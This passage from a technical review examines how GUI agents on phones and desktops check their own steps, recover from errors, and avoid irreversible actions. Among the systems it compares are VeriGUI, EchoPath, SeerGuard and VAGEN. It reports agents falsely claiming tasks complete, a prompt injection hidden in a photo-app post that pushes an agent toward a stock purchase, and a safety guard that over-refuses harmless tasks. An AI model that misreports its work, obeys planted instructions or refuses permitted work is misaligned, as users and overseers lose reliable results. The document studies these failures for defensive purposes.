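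Neither rate measures detection directly. GPT-5.1 rarely repeated the failed action but usually chose another wrong one. It may have noticed many of the failures and then tapped in the wrong place, since it was also poor at locating elements on ordinary steps. VeriGUI-3B chose the right kind of action in 79.1% of recovery attempts, but in about a third of those it got the location or other details wrong. Repeating an action can also be correct if the phone was slow to respond. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often VeriGUI's verdicts or diagnoses were correct.

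The VeriGUI paper also simulates whole tasks from recorded screens. A correct action brings up the next recorded screen, and any other action leaves the current one in place. The agent may take up to twice as many steps as the demonstration. VeriGUI-3B completed 16.7% of the tasks and VeriGUI-7B completed 23.5%. They completed 13.3% and 16.7% without a mistake, so recovery added 3.4 and 6.8 points. UI-S1-7B, which has no explicit check, had the same two scores as VeriGUI-3B, and UI-TARS-7B gained 3.3 points, so the smaller gain is not specific to VeriGUI's method. VeriGUI-7B's larger gain is better evidence for the method.

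On AndroidWorld, which uses live apps, VeriGUI-3B completed 12.6% of the tasks and VeriGUI-7B completed 25.1%, compared with 6.1% and 14.9% for the original models. Zhang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the agent has learned a general habit of checking itself. Ordinary training on phone tasks could also explain much of it, since training on successes alone had already raised step accuracy by 11 points. They didn't test the model trained only on successes on AndroidWorld. The closest comparison is UI-S1-7B, which completed 22.7%, about three tasks fewer than VeriGUI-7B.

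The extra writing raises the time per step from 1.29 to 2.40 seconds for the larger model. Whole runs take only 29% longer, partly because the agent wastes fewer steps.

### When the wrong tap opens a page

In VeriGUI's training and simulated tests, a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. In a live app, a tap on empty space usually does too, but a tap on the wrong contact opens the wrong conversation. Choosing the wrong element or the wrong kind of action accounts for 45% of the invented failures in the training data, and either mistake could easily open a page or a menu in a live app.

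To support the assumption, Zhang and colleagues cite MemGUI-Bench, a 2026 benchmark in which repeated ineffective actions led to 72.3% of the failures across 1,265 runs. This shows that loops are common, but not that most wrong actions leave the screen unchanged. An agent can loop while the screen keeps changing, as with the dropdown menu. A wrong tap could also open a page where the agent gets stuck, so the run would end in a loop even though the original mistake changed the screen.

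A wrong action is harder to detect and recover from when it changes the screen. By definition, VeriGUI should output NO_CHANGE whenever the screen differs from the prediction, even if a new page has opened. But in its training data, every failure left the screen unchanged, so the model could learn to treat any visible change as success. If it detects that it is on the wrong page, it has to leave that page before it can try again. The simulated tasks never require this because a wrong action uses up one step and leaves the agent where it was.

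Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness tests don't cover unintended pages, partial changes or crashes. AndroidWorld includes such cases, but its scores don't show how many of them VeriGUI encountered or how it handled them.

### EchoPath's verdict for a slow screen

An unchanged screen may also mean that the app hasn't finished responding. In another of the paper's examples, VeriGUI taps "Compose" in an email app and still sees the inbox because the network is slow. It reports NO_CHANGE, waits two seconds and tries again. This works, but VeriGUI has classified a delay as a failure, and an agent that immediately tapped again could open two drafts.

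Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, allow for delays. EchoPath saves successful runs on a desktop computer and replays them when the same task comes up again. When its planner has to choose a new action, it also writes an expected outcome, as VeriGUI does. A separate model call then compares the screens before and after the action and gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
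|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected outcome is visible, or other evidence proves it, such as a completed download |
| Progressed | The outcome isn't fully visible, but the screen has moved toward it, for example by opening a Save window |
| Pending | The computer still seems to be responding, and nothing clearly stands in the way |
| Blocked | The screen hasn't changed, the wrong window or an error message prevents the next step, or there is direct evidence of failure |

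A spinning loading symbol after the tap on "Compose" would fit "pending", so the agent could wait without recording a failure. If the inbox showed no sign of activity, the verdict would be less clear, because the instructions list an unchanged screen under "blocked". A slow app without a loading symbol could therefore cause a false alarm. A fixed delay before the check reduces this problem. *ARIA* waits three seconds after every interaction, even those that finish at once.

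The wrong page also fits EchoPath's verdicts better than VeriGUI's. EchoPath counts a window that prevents the next step as "blocked", and the model describes the obstacle. The risk is that a wrong step gets judged "progressed". In the podcast example, opening Profile looked like progress until the agent had seen the pages behind it.

EchoPath repairs a failed replay in one of two ways. If the recorded step still makes sense but the program can't find the button, a model looks for the button or closes a window that covers it. If the wrong application is open, or the result contradicts the recording, the planner takes over the whole task. The planner starts from the current screen, whereas Guardian first restores an earlier one. Continuing from there avoids the difficulty of restoring a desktop, but any changes made by the wrong steps remain unless the planner notices them.

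With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, EchoPath completed 145 of 159 replays, or 91.2%. This score is weak evidence of how accurate the four verdicts are, because it doesn't isolate them and an agent had already completed each task once. Zhao and colleagues measured a related check, which decides whether the current screen is a suitable place to start a replay. It accepted 49 of 50 suitable screens, but also 11 of 50 unsuitable ones. The unsuitable screens came from a different application where possible, so most should have been easy to reject.

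### Finding the cause of a failure

Recovery involves detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause and repairing it. An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. If a product page doesn't change after a tap on "Add to Cart", the agent may have missed the button, the network may be slow or the item may be sold out. The screen can look the same in all three cases, but the agent should aim again if it missed the button, wait if the network is slow and stop if the item is sold out.

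| System | Detection | Diagnosis | Repair | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | New information conflicts with the plan | Identifies the actions to withdraw | Restores the app and replans | Whole tasks, which combine all three |
| VeriGUI | The screen doesn't match the prediction | The agent writes an explanation | The agent chooses another action | Repair, through the recovery rate; detection only indirectly, through the loop rate |
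| EchoPath | One of four verdicts | The verifier describes the obstacle | Fixes one step or replans | Completed replays, which combine all three |

None of these results shows how often a diagnosis is right. *ARIA* offers some evidence on a related question, whether a failure is the agent's fault or the app's. Its evaluator receives the action and the screens before and after it, and decides whether a car's infotainment system has malfunctioned. After a second attempt at doubtful cases with a stronger model, it had flagged all five real faults, but also eight scenarios in which the system worked, so only 38.5% of its fault reports were correct. The false reports usually occurred because the agent had taken a wrong step, misread the screen or couldn't perform the required gesture.

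A single agent doing everything made this mistake more often. On the first attempt, it reported a fault in the car's system in 18 of 25 scenarios where the system worked properly. It sometimes carried out an action correctly, then misremembered what it had done and concluded that the system was at fault. A separate evaluator that never saw the earlier conversation reduced the false alarms to 10, but that version also gave up on six of the 25 scenarios without a verdict. After the stronger model repeated the doubtful cases, both versions had the same eight false alarms. A separate evaluator seems to help a weaker model most. This matters for VeriGUI because its small model judges its own actions.

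In app testing, an agent that misdiagnoses a failed step can also hide a bug by recovering from it. If a button is broken and the agent treats the failure as its own mistake, it may reach the objective another way. The test then passes, and the broken button goes unreported.

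## When a check helps an agent and when it harms it

The case for checking each step depends on the verifier being able to detect mistakes the agent couldn't avoid. It isn't obvious that it can, because the verifier and the agent are usually both language models, and in VeriGUI they are the same model. A verifier also makes its own mistakes, which can spoil a run that was going well.

### Why judging might be easier than choosing

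Some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Dai and colleagues expect that when a model operates a phone, verifying an action will also be easier than generating one. This helps an agent only if a program can list the possible actions, the verdict is shorter than the reasoning it replaces, and the verifier can tell good actions from bad ones.

A phone screen usually has few enough possible actions to list. Dai and colleagues analysed about 25,000 screens from real apps and found an average of around 20 interactive elements per screen. V-Droid's ablations suggested that such a list is useful in itself.

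A prepared list of actions helps most with simple steps. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) describes an Android agent that can hand such steps to a small model, which picks an action from the list. On nine tasks on a real phone, the small model decided 81% of the steps, and all 27 runs succeeded. For AndroidWorld, however, Ying and colleagues gave every step to a large model, because most steps there require reading the task and the screen together.

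V-Droid needs one token to give its verdict on an action, while SeeAct, an earlier agent, writes around 100 tokens to plan each step. A verdict is therefore faster to generate than a plan, but it can still be wrong.

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the verifier can tell good actions from bad ones. In V-Droid, there is support for this only after training, since the original Llama model completed no tasks as a verifier. In STEVE, GPT-4o recognises most good early steps when it can see what they led to. VeriSafe's accurate verdicts are evidence that better information helps a verifier, but they don't show that judging an action is easier for a model than choosing one. Guardian's results don't isolate the effect of its checks, so they don't support any of the three premises in particular.

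### Predicting what a tap will do

Lee and colleagues object to checking an action before it runs because of what they call the forward assessment problem. The verifier has to predict what the action will do and decide whether the result serves the user's goal, while the agent only had to choose an action.

The objection is a little too strong, because an agent that chooses well must also have some idea of what its action will do. But the agent can rely on familiar routes, such as opening Settings to change a setting, without knowing what the other buttons on the screen do. V-Droid's verifier has to score all of those buttons, including the obscure ones. Its mistakes about them matter only when a wrong action gets the highest score.

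If prediction is the difficulty, giving the agent a separate predictor should help. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tested this on AndroidWorld with Code2World-8B, a model that predicts how an action will change the interface. GPT-5.4 completed 65 of the 116 tasks alone, 68 with the predictor, and 70 when the prediction also covered parts of the app's state that the screen doesn't show. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the totals were 48, 52 and 55. These gains are modest, either because the agents could already predict most of what mattered or because the predictor wasn't good enough to add much.

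The verifier still has to notice what changed, which can be hard on a crowded desktop. A click may change half the page or only move the text cursor. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that 80.4% of an ordinary reflection agent's verdicts were correct. They traced 61 of 223 failed runs to wrong verdicts. In 43 of those runs, the verifier misread what changed on the screen, and in the other 18 it identified the change but drew the wrong conclusion.

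The remedy separates describing what changed from judging the action. A program compares the screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the differences. A model then describes each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as a new time on the clock. Its input includes where the agent clicked but not what the agent was trying to do, so the expected result is less likely to bias the description. A second model call receives the description and the intended action, and gives the verdict.

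This raised verdict accuracy to 87.5%. The separate description mattered more than the boxes. The agent completed 37.9% of its tasks with ordinary reflection, 38.1% with boxes alone, and 44.8% with the full method.

### What false alarms cost over twenty steps

A verifier's mistakes add up over a task. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent makes an error on 5% of its steps and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, it would complete a 20-step task 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

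If an added check catches 80% of the errors and the agent repairs 70% of those, 56% of all errors are removed. That leaves an unrepaired error in 2.2% of steps and raises the success rate to 64%.

This assumes that the check never flags a correct step. If it flags 5% of them, and 30% of those false alarms derail the run, another 1.4% of steps go wrong and the success rate falls to 48%. The general formula for a task of n steps is

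P = [1 − e(1 − cr) − (1 − e)fd]ⁿ

Here e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors the agent repairs. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct steps the check flags, and d is the share of false alarms that derail the run.

| Check | Steps that ruin the task | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 36% |
| No false alarms | 2.2% | 64% |
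| Flags 5% of correct steps | 3.6% | 48% |
| Flags 10% of correct steps | 5.1% | 35% |

The check does more harm than good when (1 − e)fd is greater than ecr. With these numbers, that happens when it flags more than about 10% of correct steps.

As with VeriSafe's flags, many of the alarms are false because most steps are correct. In 1,000 steps, the check catches 40 of the 50 errors but also flags about 48 of the 950 correct steps, so about 46% of its alarms are real. The check still helps, because a real alarm leads to a repair 70% of the time, while a false one derails the run 30% of the time.

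How an agent responds to an alarm can therefore matter as much as the verifier's accuracy. If only 10% of false alarms derailed the run, the check could flag about 29% of correct steps before it did net harm. False alarms do less harm in VeriSafe, whose soft feedback the agent can override, than in Guardian, which removes actions.

Measured error rates can easily be high enough for a check to harm the agent. With the same repair and derailment rates, Shang and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 imply that an agent would succeed on 35% of tasks using the prompt that flagged 8% of correct steps, about the same as with no check. Using the prompt that caught more errors but flagged 35% of correct steps, it would succeed on only 8% of tasks. The steps in that test may be harder to judge than ordinary ones, and GPT-5 judged them outside a live run.

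Coati ran into false alarms during development. In an early trial on AndroidWorld, 14 of its 32 failed runs stopped while the agent still had steps left. Ying and colleagues warn that a loose rule for giving up can end tasks that are still making progress. They changed the rule to count only consecutive failures of the same action on the same target and screen. This change and two other fixes recovered nine of the failed tasks.

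The likelihood of a repair also depends on the stage of the task, which the formula leaves out. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) restored phones to points just before and just after an agent's first error, then let other agents continue. Starting before the error instead of after it raised the success rate by 8.8 points when the error came within the first three steps, but by only 3.4 points when the agent had already taken seven or more steps. An agent that undoes its mistakes therefore seems to gain most from an alarm early in the task.

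### When the agent and the verifier make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the agent's, so that the check catches 80% of the agent's errors whatever caused them. But if the agent taps Anna because it misread the name, a verifier built on the same model may misread it too. A catch rate measured on random mistakes, or on another agent's mistakes, would then be too high.

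*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, although they caught the same errors when they came from outside. If a GUI verifier caught only the remaining 35.5% and still flagged 5% of correct steps, the success rate in the example would be about 34%, slightly lower than without the verifier.

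A verifier that misses many errors may be lenient with every model's answers rather than blind to its own mistakes in particular. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which studies questions about medical images, therefore compares how often a verifier accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers, without telling it which model wrote them. Even if the verifier accepts its own errors more often, the cause could be shared blind spots, a familiar style of answer, or something else.

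Using a different model for the check helps, but less than one might hope. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 vision-language models by which questions each got right. The correlation between two models averaged 0.67 within a family, such as models from the same series, and 0.53 across families. Some of this overlap comes from questions that are hard for every model. Still, all 17 together provided about as much information as three independent voters.

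More accurate models may even share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate. A stronger verifier could therefore be more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes are more like the agent's.

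None of these studies tested GUI agents, so the size of the effect on phones and computers is uncertain. But its cause should also apply there, because GUI agents and their verifiers use the same kinds of model.

Repeating the check doesn't solve the problem either. Han calculates the effect of requiring several checks to accept an answer. In one example, half of the answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and an average of 30% of the wrong ones. After one check, 76.9% of the accepted answers are right. Five independent checks would raise this to 99.8%. If verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, five checks raise it only to 95.3%, which leaves about 20 times as high a share of wrong answers among those accepted. The wrong answers that pass the early checks are mostly ones that tend to fool the verifier, so later checks catch fewer of them.

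Errors that the verifier can never catch also limit how much repeated checks can help. If it always misses 10% of the wrong answers in the same example, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%.

Extra checks can make results worse when the verifier sometimes rejects right answers. In an example from Han, the verifier accepts an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the first check helps. But some wrong answers pass almost every time, and few right answers pass as consistently, so after many repetitions most of the remaining answers would be wrong.

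Han advises changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more of the same checks. VeriSafe changes the source of evidence by using state information from the app itself. In Coati's faster mode, a program compares the pixels and text before and after an action, and its result overrides the model's verdict when that result is certain. A pixel comparison can't determine whether Ana was the right person to text, but it won't show that a page opened just because the agent expected one to.

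### The price of a verdict

The time and compute a check takes also affect whether it is worthwhile, especially when the agent has to wait for it. The table compares three designs on a 20-step task. The row for V-Droid assumes 50 possible actions on every screen.

| Design | Model calls used for checking | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection agent after every action | 20, usually with two screenshots each | The number of steps |
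| VeriSafe's specification | At least 3, at the start | The length of the instruction |
| V-Droid's batched scoring | 1,000 one-token verdicts, in a batch for each step | The number of steps and of possible actions |

V-Droid makes many model calls in total, but its verdicts replace the call that would otherwise choose the action. V-Droid also depends on hardware that can process a batch quickly. Dai and colleagues timed models of its size on two Nvidia 4090 graphics cards. VeriSafe makes few calls, but that count leaves out the work that developers put into each app.

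A call after every step adds time, but it can make up for part of that by preventing wasted steps. With Ma and colleagues' two-stage check, each step on OSWorld-Verified, a set of Linux tasks, took 30.8% longer than with the ordinary reflection agent. The agent needed 11.5% fewer steps, so whole tasks took only 15.8% longer. On WindowsAgentArena, they took 13.3% longer. These figures compare two kinds of check, so they don't measure how much time a check adds compared with having none.

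An agent can also save time by judging its last action and choosing the next in the same response, as VeriGUI does. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger version of VeriGUI wrote about 44% more tokens per step than the original model, but slightly fewer over a whole run (712 compared with 724). Coati's faster mode also combines the two decisions in one request to the small model, and a step takes about two seconds.

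### Whether stronger agents still benefit

V-Droid scored 59.5% on AndroidWorld, a leading result in early 2025. In October 2026, the top seven entries on the public leaderboard scored between 97.4% and 100%. Scores for individual models vary more widely. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its own agent, 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude-4.7 Opus.

Test conditions account for some of the spread in success rates. Ying and colleagues ran three open-source agents with reported success rates of around 90%. They used the same model for every agent, applied the benchmark's official step limits, and gave no credit for tasks completed by bypassing the screen. The three agents then scored between 59% and 78%. Coati scored 86.5%.

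Agents have also improved on WindowsAgentArena, where STEVE's agent completed 14.2% of the tasks in 2025. Kimi-K2.5, the best of the four models that Ma and colleagues tested, reached 52.9% with their improved check. Stronger models have appeared since and may score higher.

The more accurate an agent is, the fewer false alarms a check can raise without doing harm. If the agent in the earlier calculation made errors on only 1% of its steps, it would complete 82% of its 20-step tasks without help. The same check, with its 5% rate of false alarms, would reduce that to 68%, and only 14% of its alarms would be real. It would have to flag fewer than about 2% of correct steps to avoid doing harm.

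Coati, a strong agent, was tested with and without its verifier. The verifier compares the screens before and after each action with the expected outcome, and reviews the agent's claim that the task is complete. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Coati completed 89.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks in one trial without the verifier. In three trials with the verifier, it completed 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%. Ying and colleagues attribute the lower average to ordinary variation between trials, which is plausible, but the verifier did not visibly raise the success rate.

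The verifier did make the agent's reports more trustworthy, cutting the share of claimed completions that were false from 8.0% to 5.4%. But it also seems to have raised many false alarms. Without the verifier, the agent made nine false claims in the whole trial, yet the verifier rejected about 20 claims per trial. If the agent was still making false claims at the same rate, more than half of those rejections were mistakes. The agent went on to complete 40 of the 61 tasks affected, but some of those 40 may already have been complete.

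Strong models may gain less from a separate step check because they detect many errors on their own. In 65 of Lim and colleagues' cases, Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 34 tasks when it started just before another agent's error and 33 when it started just after. GUI-Owl-7B, an older and smaller model, fell from 27 to 16. Gemini had no separate verifier but could detect the error from the screen and the history.

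A good framework around the model can still make a large difference. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 22 of 80 cases alone, in 35 with the FinalRun framework, and in 54 with MobileRun, a framework that reassesses the state and replans. Not all of MobileRun's gain comes from checking. MobileRun also nearly doubled the model's success rate on tasks started from scratch, and the model alone recovered in 33 cases when Lim and colleagues switched off its explicit reasoning.

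The clearest evidence that checks still matter comes from Ma and colleagues, who ran each comparison three times. Their improved check raised the success rate of all four models on both desktop benchmarks, by an average of 5.9 points on OSWorld-Verified and 5.0 on WindowsAgentArena. The gain didn't shrink for the stronger models: Kimi-K2.5 had the highest score on OSWorld-Verified and also the largest gain, from 52.4% to 59.7%. Some tasks that had succeeded with the ordinary check failed with the improved one, but on OSWorld-Verified about four times as many changed from failure to success. Every agent in the experiment already had a check, so the results measure the benefit of improving a check, not of adding one to an agent that has none.

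These desktop agents still failed often, so their verifiers had many real errors to catch. Verifiers may also have many errors to catch on phones outside the benchmarks. *HyMobileAgent*'s agent completed 42.0% of tasks in a test on physical devices, about half its success rate on AndroidWorld. If those tasks took around 20 steps and any error made the task fail, the agent would have made an error on about 4% of steps, close to the 5% in the calculation.

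## Actions that cannot be undone and effects that do not show on the screen

In the formula for a 20-step task, r is the chance that the agent repairs an error once a check catches it. For a completed bank transfer, r may be close to zero, so even a perfect verifier that runs after the action can only report the loss. Other errors leave no trace on the screen, and a verifier that compares screenshots will miss them however accurate it is. Checking before the action can stop an irreversible mistake, but detecting an error that doesn't show on the screen requires a verifier that uses other evidence.

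### When a late verdict can still help

Yu and colleagues, who designed SeerGuard, argue for checking an action before it runs, because one wrong tap on a phone can buy something, leak private data, delete files or change a system setting, and often nobody can reverse the result. The argument is sound for actions that cannot be undone, but the four examples differ a lot in how reversible they are. Someone who knows the old value of a setting can usually restore it, but nobody can make leaked data private again.

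Many actions can be undone only in some circumstances. If an agent deletes the wrong file and the file goes to a recycle bin, checking the deletion minutes later is nearly as good as checking it beforehand. The later check is much less useful if the agent deleted the file from a command line, which usually bypasses the bin, or emptied the bin in the next step to free up space.

Recalling a message may not fully undo sending it. If the messaging app lets a sender remove a text from both phones, the agent can delete its text to Anna, but she will still know what it said if she has already read it. That matters far more for a medical result than for a dinner time. An email program that holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it lets the agent cancel the message completely during that time, because nothing has left the computer yet.

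If the user can cancel an order within an hour, there is plenty of time to check it after it is placed. But cancelling takes several more steps, any of which can go wrong, and the agent may not get the same price or the last seat on the flight again.

A check after the action prevents harm only if there is enough time to complete the check and reverse the action, and if the reversal restores what matters. Suppose a check before the action catches 60% of wrong actions, and a check afterwards catches 90% because it can use the resulting screen. If the agent can fully reverse a share v of the errors it catches, the later check prevents 0.9v of the harm. Leaving false alarms aside, it prevents more harm than the earlier check when v is above two thirds. The value of v is close to 1 for files moved to a recycle bin and close to 0 for bank transfers.

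An agent could therefore check most actions afterwards and only a few in advance, much as VeriSafe reserves its binding block for critical actions. It would have to know which actions to check in advance, and it can't always tell from a label such as "Send".

### SeerGuard predicts the result first

SeerGuard, released in July 2026, runs two checks before the agent acts. It first reads the user's instruction and rejects openly malicious requests. It then sends each action the agent proposes, along with the screenshot, to a world model, a model that predicts how an action will change the app. The world model writes a description of the next state, a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a short reason, and the task ends if the verdict is unsafe.

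The prediction is in words because safety rarely depends on how the next screen looks. If the agent is about to flip a switch in the settings, the useful prediction is that the phone will then accept apps from unknown sources. An image of the switch in its new position would take much more computation and add little.

Recordings of harmful phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues trained their eight-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 148,000 examples. These include general safety questions in text, phone screens with safety labels, invented descriptions of risky taps in 100 popular apps, and yes-or-no questions about what a screen will show next.

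They tested SeerGuard on MobileSafetyBench, which has 150 high-risk phone tasks and 100 low-risk ones. Their results combine two kinds of failure into a single cost:

cost = αC + (1 − α)R

Here C is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed, R is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused, and α sets how much the first failure counts relative to the second. C and R can be calculated from the cost at two values of α. For GPT-5.1 without SeerGuard, the cost is 0.301 at α = 0.8 and 0.192 at α = 0.5, so C ≈ 0.37 and R ≈ 0.01. The table shows the results of the same method for the other agents, and for a corresponding score for correct behaviour.

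| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | High-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 49% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 69% | 65% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 49% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 79% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 13% | 66% | 34% | 17% |

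SeerGuard cut the completion of high-risk tasks by about two thirds for every agent, but it also stopped GPT-5.1 and Gemini from finishing about a quarter of the low-risk tasks. If needless refusals and harmful completions counted equally, GPT-5.1's combined penalty would fall only from 0.192 to 0.173. The case for SeerGuard therefore depends on harmful completions being much worse than needless refusals, which is a reasonable assumption for payments but less so for calendar entries.

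Nearly all of SeerGuard's protection comes from checking actions. With only the instruction screening, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 38% of the high-risk tasks, but with only the action check it completed 13%. The user's instruction sounds harmless in 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to open a photo-sharing app, where a post contains an instruction to buy 100 shares of Nvidia. SeerGuard stopped the agent as it was about to open the stock-trading app.

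MobileRisk contains 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded runs. The reported precision and recall imply that SeerGuard's model missed 21 of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 41 of the safe ones, while GPT-5.1, used as the judge, missed 42 and raised 24 false alarms. SeerGuard's advantage thus comes mostly from flagging more runs as unsafe, and its overall accuracy is only slightly higher (69.6% compared with 67.6%).

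An alarm for an irreversible action also has to come at the right step. Yu and colleagues score this timing as 1 − d/5, with a minimum of zero, where d is the number of steps between the first alarm and the first unsafe action. SeerGuard averaged 0.36, which was the best of the systems compared but still low. An alarm one step early and an alarm one step late both score 0.8, although only the early one could stop a payment.

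The model correctly answered 76.2% of the yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would show, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. People got about one in six wrong, which suggests that the current screen often doesn't contain the answer.

However, forecasting well isn't enough to detect unsafe runs. MobileWorld, trained to predict screens but without the safety examples, forecast slightly better than the model it started from but found only 51% of the unsafe runs, compared with 64%. Yu and colleagues didn't test SeerGuard's model without its written forecast, so it's unclear how much the forecast contributes to the verdict.

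A deeper problem is that SeerGuard checks for danger more than for mistakes. In one training example, the user asks for a white T-shirt from Amazon, the agent taps the checkout button, and the label is "unsafe" because the next screen handles payment. But the user asked for the purchase, and opening a payment page doesn't commit them to paying. The model's instructions also list actions that are hard to undo as a risk in themselves, which makes a text to the right person as suspect as a text to the wrong one.

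SeerGuard is fast enough to run before every action. Each check takes about 1.7 seconds and uses about 3,400 tokens. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the average time per task fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes because refused tasks end early.

### Asking the user to confirm

The person who wanted the T-shirt could have settled this in a second. Yu and colleagues give their agents an action for asking the user to confirm, but SeerGuard itself refuses and stops. If it asked instead, the user would only have to glance at the phone after a false alarm, and the task could continue.

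A question helps only if it exposes the mistake. "Send 'Dinner is at eight' to Anna?" gives the user a chance to notice a wrong name, while "Send this message?" makes it easy to say yes without checking. The agent also has to ask at the right time, but there is little evidence on how well agents do this. Yu and colleagues measure refusals rather than questions. Their MobileRisk results are the closest substitute, since an agent that recognises a risky action has most of what it needs to ask about it. If SeerGuard had asked a question at each alarm, it would have interrupted 40% of the safe runs and asked nothing in 21% of the unsafe ones. People who get that many needless questions may start approving them without reading.

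Alternatively, an agent could follow a fixed rule and ask the user before every payment, message to another person and permanent deletion, whether or not anything seems wrong. The agent would then have to recognise only the kind of action, which is easier than recognising danger but still not trivial when a button's effect is uncertain. The rule suits someone who sends two messages a day through an agent better than someone who sends 200 and would have to approve each one.

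A second model could also answer in the user's place. Sahu and Pandey describe an agent on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr that ordered the right logo design but sometimes went on to place another order. They propose that a stronger model confirm the state of the task before the agent declares it finished or does anything irreversible. They tested this check only when the agent declared the task finished.

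Their test of four models as possible gatekeepers used 16 screens, 14 showing unfinished tasks and two showing completed orders. None of the models classified an unfinished task as finished, an error that would make an agent stop too early. When an agent is about to order again, the dangerous error is missing an existing order, which would lead to a duplicate. Claude identified both completed orders, GPT-4o and a large Qwen model identified one each, and a small Qwen model identified neither. Two screens are too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a model suited to deciding when to stop can be weak at deciding whether to order again.

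### Verifiers that go and look

Even when a mistake can be undone, a verifier has to detect it first, and some mistakes don't show in the screenshots taken before and after the step. A document can show the new text on the screen while the file on disk still holds the old text. An upload can fail without a warning, and a tap can change a setting on a page that the agent never opens.

One remedy is to let the verifier use the device after the agent has stopped. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called VAGEN, which gathers the easiest evidence first. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did, which omits the agent's stated plans so that its mistaken beliefs don't influence the verdict. If the answer isn't clear, VAGEN opens earlier screenshots. It uses the computer itself only if the answer is still unclear, by clicking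 through the interface or running shell commands and short Python programs. For instance, it can open a shop's order page to check whether the agent bought a book.

Sahu and Pandey cite VAGEN for raising accuracy on OSWorld-Verified from 84.7% to 92.9%. Both figures are in the original paper, where 84.7% is the score of the best verifier confined to the recorded run. The next-best verifier after VAGEN was ProRe, an earlier system that also probes the device. It scored 87.3%, 5.6 points below VAGEN. All of these verifiers used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

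A verifier's measured accuracy also depends on the reference verdicts. Cui and colleagues first compared the verifiers with the benchmark's own test programs. VAGEN's verdicts matched the programs' 83.1% of the time, and those of the best recording-only verifier matched 78.1% of the time. Two researchers then reviewed the runs by hand. They found no errors among the accepted runs, but agreed that 34 of the roughly 160 rejected runs had succeeded. In one of these, the agent had to name a photograph after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the program accepted only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg". The figures of 84.7% and 92.9% use the corrected verdicts.

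By those verdicts, VAGEN wrongly accepted about 14 of 125 failed runs, compared with about 30 for the best recording-only verifier. Operating the interface helped most. VAGEN's accuracy, measured against the test programs, fell from 83.1% to 79.4% when it could no longer click through the apps, but only to 82.0% when it lost the shell and Python.

VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps and 12 screenshots per check, while ProRe needed 25 steps and twice as many screenshots. VAGEN can also change what it inspects. When Cui and colleagues repeat a check on the same machine, they restrict VAGEN to reading, but they enforce this with instructions and a second model's judgement. They recommend running such verifiers in an isolated environment.

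### Two systems named VeriCUA

Two research groups released verifiers named VeriCUA in October 2026. Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues trained one to choose its checks well. Qiushi Sun, Da Yu and colleagues, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, built the other to read files and databases as well as screens.

Wang and Lu's VeriCUA divides the work between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as met, violated or unresolved. It sends the unresolved ones to the probe, a GUI agent that looks for evidence in the live apps and reports back. The judge can use the probe twice, and the probe can take up to 15 steps each time.

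How the judge words a condition can decide the result. In one task, the agent had to switch off the Presenter Console setting in a presentation. An untrained judge asked the probe whether the setting was off, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding it. The trained judge also named the menu that contains the setting, and the probe needed two steps. In another task, every slide had to have notes. GPT-5.4 as judge asked for a comparison of all the slides, while the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which is enough to prove failure.

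Training rewards the judge for correct verdicts and for not probing without need:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots alone and with probability q after probing. Its average reward is 1.7p − 0.7 if it decides at once and q − 0.3 if it probes. When q is 0.9, probing earns a higher average reward if p is below about 0.76. The judge therefore learns to probe when the screenshots leave real doubt and to decide at once otherwise.

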